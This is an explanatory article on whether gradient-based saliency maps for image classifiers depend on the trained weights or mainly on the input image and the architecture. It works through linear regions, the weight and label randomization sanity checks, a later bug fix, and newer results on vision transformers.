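# Whether saliency maps reflect a network's function or only its input

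## Classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image given to an image classifier, a neural network that sorts images into classes. The score is meant to show how much the pixel mattered to the network's decision, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts these maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. Many of them come from the gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

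Such a map could depend on the function the network has learned, its particular weights, its layout before any training, or mostly the image itself. The difference matters to anyone looking for a fault in a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a classifier that told wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background. A map that depends on the learned function could expose this fault by marking the snow. A map that would be the same for any network given the same photograph would not change after someone repaired the fault, so it does not help to find it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue on these grounds that a method for debugging has to respond to the model's parameters. Looking at the map does not settle whether it does. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*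 (2026), visual inspection is not enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Jaheen (2026) notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that people take a map that highlights the lesion on a mammogram as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. Jaheen scored maps from three networks on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. The peaks of one kind of map, Grad-CAM, hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in the others. Dense tissue can hide lesions, so the gap might have come from the images alone. To check, Jaheen computed a map without any classifier, by marking small spots that stand out from their surroundings, and also computed maps from networks with random weights. The image-only map also did worse in dense breasts, but its gap was smaller than those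 of the networks' maps (after correction for multiple tests, this difference remained significant for only one of three methods). The maps from the random networks showed no gap. Differences in the kinds of cases, chiefly in lesion type, explained about half or more of each gap, but part of each gap seems to reflect what the networks had learned.

### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (the biases) and, except for the last layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which together make up the network's parameters, until the outputs fit a set of labelled images. The usual nonlinear function is the rectified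 linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With three layers of weights, the whole network is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each W is a matrix of weights and each b₁, b₂, b₃ a list of biases. Wang and colleagues write networks of any depth in this nested form. It covers convolutional networks too: a convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the image, and this amounts to a matrix multiplication once one has arranged the image patches in columns.

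The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that if a unit contributes equally to every logit, its contribution cancels.

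Saliency maps usually explain a logit rather than a probability. This choice goes back at least to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class by maximizing its raw score, because its probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. Their saliency maps use the derivative of the same score. In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit of one chosen class.

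### One linear function per region

A ReLU does one of two things to its input: it passes it on unchanged, or it outputs zero. Suppose we know, for some image, which units are active (have a positive output). Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The ReLUs then drop out of the formula:

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃) = w·x + b

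The list w holds one coefficient per input number, and b is a single constant. The formula holds for every image that makes the same units active. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) defines a linear region as the set of all such inputs. When the input crosses into another region, at least one unit switches on or off, and w and b can both change. The biases enter the formula only through b, but they also help determine which units are active, and therefore where the boundaries between regions lie.

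A small network from Serra and colleagues makes this concrete. It has two inputs and six ReLU units, which cut the plane into 20 regions. Five of the units are enough to follow one output, h₅:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)
- h₃ = ReLU(−h₁ − 3h₂ + 4) and h₄ = ReLU(−3h₁ − h₂ + 4)
- h₅ = ReLU(h₃ + 3h₄ − 4)

Working through the units at three points gives three different linear functions.

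| Input (x₁, x₂) | Active among h₁, h₂ | h₅ in that region | w | b | Value of h₅ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | h₁ | 10x₁ − 10x₂ + 12 | (10, −10) | 12 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | neither | 12 | (0, 0) | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 2) | h₂ | −6x₁ − 6x₂ + 36 | (−6, −6) | 36 | 6 |

At (2, 1) a small change in either input has no effect, and the whole output comes from the constant.

Terminology varies. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses "activation region" for a set of inputs with the same active units, and "linear region" for a connected set on which the gradient does not jump. The two can differ, for example when an entire layer outputs zero, but their numbers are generically very similar. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They counted within a plane through the origin and two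 training images, which has far fewer dimensions than the full input space. The count started near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for a network of 60 units, and changed little during training.

How much w changes from one region to the next is what matters for saliency maps. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many regions of trained networks carry similar linear functions. But in *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel along a line between two images that look identical to a person, and found that the derivatives changed significantly. Both findings can be true, because even a short line may cross many borders between regions.

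### The maps

The simplest case is a classifier with no hidden layers, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w for every input. If w = (2, −1) and b = 3, the output is 4 at the input (1, 1) and −2 at (0, 5), but the gradient is (2, −1) at both. Changing b to −10 lowers every output by 13, which may well change the predicted class, but the gradient is still (2, −1), so it carries no information about b.

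Simonyan and colleagues start from this linear model and extend it to deep networks by approximating the logit near a given image with w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. For a ReLU network the approximation is exact throughout the image's linear region. Five maps build on this gradient:

- The input-gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the logit changes with input number i; to draw it, Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign and keep the largest value among a pixel's colour channels.
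- Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, is a first-order estimate of how far the logit would fall if one set that input to zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues explain.
- Integrated gradients, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any feature (for images, typically a black one), and multiply the average by the input's distance from the baseline.
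- SmoothGrad, (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with its own random Gaussian noise εₖ.
- Grad-CAM, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), adds up the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer (the grids of numbers that its filters produce), weighting each by αₖ, the average over all grid positions of the logit's derivative with respect to that feature map.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. Their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is one form of a property called completeness. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking SmoothGrad maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Grad-CAM maps, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), are much coarser than the rest, with a grid of 14 × 14 cells on two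 standard networks. All five methods use the true gradient, unlike guided backpropagation, which changes the rule for passing derivatives back through a ReLU.

On the linear model, SmoothGrad gives w again, because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy. Gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ, and integrated gradients give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). (Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print an extra factor of one half in the formula for integrated gradients. The gradient equals w all along the line, so its average is w.) Grad-CAM does not apply, because it needs a convolutional layer. Of the other four maps, including the plain gradient, only gradient times input and integrated gradients contain the input, and none contains b.

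The maps differ more when the function includes a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give x a score of 1, because the gradient averages 1/2 between 0 and 2 and is multiplied by the change in x, which is 2.

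### Measuring whether two maps agree

To tell whether a map has changed, one needs a measure of similarity. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties this equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no monotonic relation. A good deal turns on whether one takes absolute values first. The maps (3, 1, −2) and (−3, −1, 2) have a correlation of −1 with their signs and of 1 without them. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions for this reason.

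Spearman correlation takes no account of where the pixels lie. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, does. It slides a small window over both maps and compares their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ₁₂ inside it:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable, and the final SSIM is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide. To see what unrelated maps would score, they compared gradient maps with random noise over 50 images. The average SSIM was 0.0003, and the rank correlations were just as close to zero.

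Saliency maps of the same prediction by the same network can differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What "depends on" can mean

The input-gradient depends on the input only through the linear region containing it, since the gradient equals w throughout that region and changes only when the image crosses a border. This is the core of the property called weak dependence. Gradient times input also varies within a region because it multiplies each coefficient by the pixel's value, so a bright pixel and a dark one can get very different scores from the same coefficient.

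A saliency map that depends on a network's parameters may still not reflect its function, meaning the mapping from images to outputs, because different parameters can give the same function. In the small network above, for example, we can double the weights going into h₁, so that h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + 2x₂), and halve the weights with which h₃ and h₄ use it. The output and its gradient stay the same for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call two such networks functionally equivalent and require a method to give both the same map, a condition they call implementation invariance. The input-gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all meet it because they use only f and its derivatives. Grad-CAM also uses the values inside one layer, which the function alone does not determine, so Sarpong and Commey list its invariance as dependent on the layer.

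A map can meet this condition without capturing the whole function. For example, changing b from 3 to −10 in the linear model gives a different function with the same gradient at every input.

A network's architecture is the number and kind of layers, the size of the filters and the connections between them, which people choose before training starts. A convolutional network with random weights already processes images in a structured way, and researchers have used such networks to remove noise from a picture without any other training data. A map that does not depend on the parameters may therefore still carry some information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

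## Testing maps by randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests to find out which saliency maps depend on more than the architecture and the image. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the label test, they retrained the same architecture on images with shuffled labels. In both, they checked whether the maps changed. If a map stays the same, it carries no information about what the randomization destroyed. A change meets only a minimum requirement, and some critics doubt even that. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of classification task confounds the results.

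### Randomizing the weights

For their tests on photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used a popular copy of Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. Its top five guesses include the right class 93.9% of the time. They randomized the network in 17 steps, one block of layers per step, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working down towards the input. At each step they drew new random values for all the weights, biases and normalization parameters in the block and left the blocks above it random, so after the last step nothing the network had learned remained. They call this cascading randomization.

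They did the same with two small networks, a convolutional one and a multilayer perceptron (a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer), trained to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes. On MNIST, the networks reached test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%, respectively. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

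In a cascade, the effects of randomizing successive layers accumulate, so it is hard to tell which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They compared maps using both versions of the rank correlation, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of edges in each part of a map.

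Input-gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that maps from two other methods did not change on any network or data set, however many layers were random. These methods were guided backpropagation, which passes only positive derivatives back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The reported lack of change later turned out to be partly due to a programming error.

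Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the HOG correlation reflected this similarity to the original maps. But the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Randomizing single layers gave similar results for all these methods.

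Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps were among those that changed least, together with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse. An enlarged map hardly varies within a window of five pixels, so both variances and the covariance in the SSIM formula are close to zero. The constant C₂ then dominates the factor that contains them, and this factor comes out near 1 for almost any pair of such maps. A high SSIM between two Grad-CAM maps may therefore be little evidence that they are alike.

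### The programming error

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two other standard ImageNet classifiers, using 200 images. Their guided backpropagation maps did not match the published ones. In a footnote, they report confirming a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers, those near the input, were randomized.

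In an erratum to their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the statement that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to randomized weights, since randomizing the lower layers does distort the map. The map is still invariant to the weights of the higher layers, and it looks very similar to the input image even when the network is completely random. They concluded that their overall findings stand.

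That seems right for the main finding. The last layer decides which class the network predicts, so a map that ignores this layer cannot explain the prediction. But one of the most striking illustrations is now doubtful. Adebayo and colleagues also computed guided backpropagation maps for an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and for a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. The bug affected networks with random early layers, including this copy, so the comparison should not count for much unless someone repeats it with corrected code.

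Sixt and colleagues also found that many methods besides guided backpropagation failed the weight test. They tested a range of modified backpropagation methods, which replace the backward rules of the gradient with others. One family, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the value of the logit and divides it among the inputs of each unit, layer by layer. Most forms of LRP failed, as did deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and several others. Their maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had become random. For some methods, randomizing the last layer only flipped the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and used the higher score. Among the modified methods, only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, passed.

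A related check, which randomized no weights, compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. For the methods that had failed, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the rest, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods that failed did so because of their backward rules.

### Why absolute values give a different answer

In gradient times input and integrated gradients, each score is the product of a pixel's value (or its distance from the baseline) and a gradient term. Randomizing the weights changes only the gradient term. Take four pixels with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that the gradient terms are (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in the random one. The maps are then

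- (4, −3, 2, −1) for the trained network
- (4, 3, −2, −1) for the random network

The two maps are identical in absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1 if we ignore the signs. It drops to 0.2 if we keep the signs, and to −0.2 if we then reverse every sign in the second map.

Such reversals explain why the signed correlation falls to zero so early. Reversing the signs of all the weights that lead directly to a logit also reverses the logit's gradient. A random draw from a distribution that is symmetric around zero is as likely to produce one set of weights as its reverse, so once the output layer is random, positive and negative correlations cancel on average, whatever the image and the layers below. The same argument holds for the plain gradient, which fits the original finding that the signed correlations of the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all coincided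 on Inception v3. A signed correlation of zero shows that the signs have become random, but not that the shape of the map depends on the learned weights.

Taking absolute values removes the signs and leaves the pixel values, so brighter pixels tend to get larger scores from any network. Real gradient terms also differ in size, which lowers the correlation below 1 but not to zero.

### The dispute over black pixels

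The Google researchers relied on absolute values alone before they added the signed correlation. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested 200 images per data set and claimed that networks with random weights produce maps visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. They conjectured that such maps mostly reflect low-level features, which a convolutional architecture can pick up even without training. The plain gradient's maps still changed more than those of any other method they tested.

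Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied in defense of integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued that the correlations were high because the analysis removed the signs of the scores and included black pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero in every network, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black.

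Shared zeros alone can produce a high rank correlation. Suppose that a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps, that the other scores are positive and unrelated, and that tied pixels receive their average rank. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the covariance of the ranks is q(1 − q)/4 and their variance is (1 − q³)/12, so for a large image

ρ ≈ 3q / (1 + q + q²)

This gives 0.86 if half the pixels are zero and 0.98 if 80% are. It agrees with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which the correlation between random vectors exceeded 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. If the maps keep their signs, the zeros rank in the middle, between the negative and positive scores, and add hardly anything to the correlation as long as there are about as many negative scores as positive ones.

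Sundararajan and Taly measured the size of these effects on 50 MNIST images and a small convolutional network:

| Rank correlation between the maps of trained and randomized networks | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| With signs, all pixels | 0.0 |

They then multiplied the same kind of image by random vectors, with no network involved, and compared the absolute values of the products on the non-black pixels. The correlation was 0.424, so the 0.4 remaining in the table is about what one would expect from the image and a random gradient.

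They also objected to the way people draw the maps. When they used separate colour channels for positive and negative scores, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the network became random. The usual display also hides the size of the scores, because the software stretches each map to the same range of brightness. It would not show, for example, that the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero as the network became random.

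Sundararajan and Taly seem right that the near-perfect correlations on MNIST were an artifact. The correction matters less for photographs, where far fewer pixels equal the baseline. It also does not explain away the visual similarity, since many displays drop the sign and a viewer then sees mainly the shape. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the experiments had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agree that visualizations need more work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, responded to the criticism by reporting the correlations with and without signs.

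### Shuffling the labels

The label test uses a network that has learned its training data, whereas the second map in the weight test comes from a network that can no longer classify images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until they fitted more than 95% of these labels. A network can do this only by memorizing, so accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The researchers then computed maps for the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels.

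Randomizing the labels tests whether a saliency map depends on the relation between images and labels. As an example, Adebayo and colleagues imagine assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and training a network on them. If a scan's map is the same for this network as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The results were similar to those of the weight test. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into more separate patches. Guided backpropagation maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In gradient times input and integrated gradients, mainly the signs changed, and the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

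This evidence is narrower than the evidence from the weight test. Both data sets contain small greyscale images, and the effect on gradient times input and integrated gradients was especially strong on MNIST because its background pixels are zero. Adebayo and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network on shuffled labels.

### Leaving out the multiplication by the input

If the pixel values keep the maps similar, leaving them out should make the maps less similar. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this with integrated gradients in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They computed the usual map and a second one that omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), keeping only the averaged gradient.

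They ran the cascade on an Inception network, with ten random draws for each step. From the third randomized layer on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the usual maps, which include it, still showed the structure of the image. The SSIM without the factor was almost half of that with it. Spearman correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first step, so it did not separate them, which fits the argument about signs above. Similarly, in the label test on MNIST, the maps of the network trained on random labels still showed the digit with the factor, but almost no structure without it.

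Kokhlikyan and colleagues also drew maps for eight methods without multiplying by the input. The maps from all the methods that use the true gradient changed, and so did those from DeepLIFT. They recommend computing maps both with and without the multiplication, which takes little extra computation and shows how much of a map comes from the input image. They averaged over only ten images, but the contrast is large.

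They then turned to text and tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive from negative film reviews. Both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, and the median cosine similarity to the original was near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of these numbers. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, and the numbers have no visible pattern comparable to the outline of an object. So multiplying by the input does not always make a method insensitive to the weights. Its effect depends on the kind of input and on how one combines the scores.

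### Newer classifiers and newer maps

The tests soon became standard for new methods. To help existing methods pass, Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed computing a map for every class and having the classes compete for each pixel. Others have since applied the weight test to vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them by attention. Attention computes from the image how much each patch should draw on every other.

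*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) has the broadest recent comparison, covering two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 565 ImageNet images. The table gives the similarity between the original maps and those at the end of the cascade. Each cell lists the rank correlation of absolute values, then the HOG correlation.

| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
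| Input-gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

The methods rank in broadly the same order as in 2018. Input-gradients and Grad-CAM keep little or nothing of the original map, while integrated gradients keep some of it on all three networks, including the transformer. αβ-LRP, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, has the highest rank correlation on the transformer.

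These networks were only partly randomized. The researchers kept the trained normalization layers and, in the transformer, the position information and the weights that compute the attention. Some of the remaining similarity may therefore come from learned parameters. The numbers are also not directly comparable with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who randomized the normalization parameters of Inception v3 as well.

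LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that use no gradients, had HOG correlations of about 0.86 on VGG-16 and the transformer. Both divide the image into regions of similar colour and give each region one score. The borders depend only on the image, so they stay the same when the network changes. The rank correlations were much lower, between 0.08 and 0.26, because the regions' scores did change.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward computations themselves. It treats a backward pass as a set of random paths from the output to the input and measures how much the distribution over these paths changes. By the end of the cascade, the distributions for the trained and randomized networks differed about as much as those for two independent random networks, even with αβ-LRP, whose maps stayed similar. So the computation depends on the weights, but much of this dependence disappears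 when the results are summed into a single score per pixel. The researchers acknowledge that the computation's dependence on the weights doesn't help users, who see only the map.

Maps designed for transformers have mostly done well on these tests. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of DeiT-small, a compact transformer, from the top block down, and finds that the maps degrade. Its evidence is a set of pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures the effect for HiT, a transformer designed to make each patch's contribution readable. After randomization, the maps had a low rank correlation with the originals and a somewhat higher Pearson correlation.

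A low similarity score between two maps is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps would score. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which looks for a mask of pixels that suffice for the network. The researchers were concerned that their masks resemble the output of an edge detector, so they randomized all the network's parameters and computed the masks again for 100 ImageNet images. The new masks had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 and a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the originals. The regions selected by the two masks overlapped by only 4% of their combined area. This small overlap is good evidence that the masks depend on the weights. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence, because masks have no negative values and even unrelated ones get a positive score.

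Researchers also vary the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers instead of working down from the top, and uses a single batch of 32 pet photographs. It measures change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps. This measure shows no change if every sign in a map flips, whereas the signed correlation used by Adebayo and colleagues would fall from 1 to −1.

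Some new methods still fail the weight-randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes SplitLRP, a form of LRP based on splitting a network into the difference of two convex functions. After the researchers randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn image features into class scores, the SplitLRP maps were almost identical to the originals, with a HOG correlation of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00.

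## How the input gets into the map

Randomizing the layers that compute the class scores barely changes the maps from guided backpropagation and most forms of LRP, so the shape of these maps must come from the earlier layers and the image. An image can shape a map through multiplication by its pixel values, the pattern of units it activates, and backward rules that discard negative numbers. Discarding negative numbers has the most serious effect, because it can make the map almost completely independent of the later layers.

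### Multiplying random numbers by an image

Like Sundararajan and Taly, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients. They drew two vectors from a truncated normal or uniform distribution and compared the two products. The structure of the image dominated both, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits.

A short calculation shows how this depends on contrast. If we ignore signs, the logarithm of each product is log|xᵢ| + log|uᵢ|. The first term is the same for both products, and the second is independent noise. If the logarithms of the pixel values have variance s² and the random numbers are normal, the correlation between the logarithms of the two products is

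ρ = s² / (s² + π²/8)

For pixel values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the correlation is only 0.11 when they range from 0.25 to 1, but 0.59 when they range from 0.01 to 1.

A viewer sees more of the image than these correlations suggest. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the average of |xᵢuᵢ| over a small patch is close to the brightness of the patch times a constant. The random numbers make the picture grainy, but the digit is still visible. Similarly, the integrated gradients map of a linear model with random weights is a noisy version of the image, even though the model's gradient map is white noise.

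Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied an image by the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. The result closely resembled saliency maps of the same image. Multiplying by the input only partly explains the resemblance, because a plain gradient can mark edges too.

### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results (sum-pooling):

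l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border, each pixel feeds into the nine units around it. An active unit passes back the filter weight that connects it to the pixel, and an inactive unit passes back nothing. The gradient is therefore

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running over −1, 0 and 1

As with any input-gradient of a ReLU network, the pixel values affect the map only by determining which units are active. In an evenly lit area all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same score, either the sum of the filter weights or zero. The score can change only where the pattern of active units changes, which tends to happen at edges.

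A one-dimensional example is small enough to work through by hand. The signal is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1), which has one edge in the middle, and the filter is (1, −3, 1), with units at positions 2 to 5.

| Position of the unit | Weighted sum | Active? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1 | no |
| 3 | 0.1 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.8 | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 − 3 + 1 = −1.9 | no |
| 5 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | no |

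Only the unit at position 3 is active, so the gradient is a single copy of the filter centred there: (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0). This is an edge map, even though the filter is untrained and the network has no output classes.

The map also depends on the filter. For a step from a up to b, the unit just before the edge computes b − 2a, so it is active only if the brightness more than doubles. A step from 0.6 to 1 therefore gives a gradient of zero everywhere. With the opposite filter, (−1, 3, −1), the units in flat areas are active, and the one just before the edge is inactive if the brightness more than doubles. In a long signal the gradient is then 1 in the flat areas and 2, −2, 2 around the edge. A filter with only positive weights activates every unit on a positive signal, so the edge does not appear in the gradient. (This is rare for random filters: all nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter have the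 same sign in one case out of 256.) The image therefore determines where the map can change, and the weights determine the scores. This is consistent with the randomization tests, in which gradient maps did change.

Adebayo and colleagues only tentatively suggest that something similar happens in stacked convolutional layers. Their example is also a special case, because it has one filter and gives every unit the same positive weight in the output. In a wider network with random output weights, the contributions of different filters tend to cancel, as the analysis of guided backpropagation below shows.

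### What the architecture contributes

The edge map depends on the convolution, which is part of the architecture. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) measured how much saliency falls on the object in untrained networks. They studied a fixed rule, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, that can be added to a network's layers. The rule has no trainable parameters and adjusts each unit's output according to the average input at the eight neighbouring positions. For MNIST digits, they took the absolute gradient of the correct class's logit and divided its average over the digit's pixels by its average over the remaining pixels. The table gives their logarithmic scores as ratios.

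| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the fixed rule | about 8 | about 13 |
| Without it | about 12 | about 3 |

The ordinary network with random weights already had about twelve times as much saliency per pixel on the digit as on the background, and training reduced this ratio. A map that centres on the object is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to use the object.

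Cohen and Gilmore also tested what the trained networks rely on by replacing pixels with noise, which doesn't require gradients. In the ordinary network, noise on the digit lowered the accuracy to 74.4%, and noise on the same number of background pixels lowered it to 67.0%. The network's accuracy therefore depended at least as much on the background, even though its saliency was higher on the digit. In the network with the fixed rule, the map was consistent with the noise test, where accuracy was 60.5% with noise on the digit and 96.3% with noise on the background.

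The rule had a different effect in a multilayer perceptron. When the researchers blocked the backward path through the rule, the gradient fell from about 4 × 10⁻² per pixel to 4 × 10⁻¹³, so practically all of the saliency came from the rule, a formula that training could not change. The maps were stronger on the digit, yet noise on the background did more damage than noise on the digit. The networks are small and the images simple, but the perceptron is a clear case in which the network's design determines where a true gradient appears on the image.

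### Backward rules that rebuild the image

In all the cases so far, the backward pass computes the true gradient. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation use other rules for the ReLU. Let y be the number that enters the ReLU on the way forward and R the derivative that arrives from above on the way back. The rules are:

- The gradient passes R on if y is positive.
- Deconvolution passes R on if R is positive.
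- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

Otherwise, the rule passes on zero. For a unit with y = 2 and R = −3, for example, the gradient passes on −3, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation pass on 0. For y = −2 and R = 3, only deconvolution passes on 3. In the one-filter network above, every R equals 1, so guided backpropagation and the gradient give the same edge map. They differ when some of the output weights are negative.

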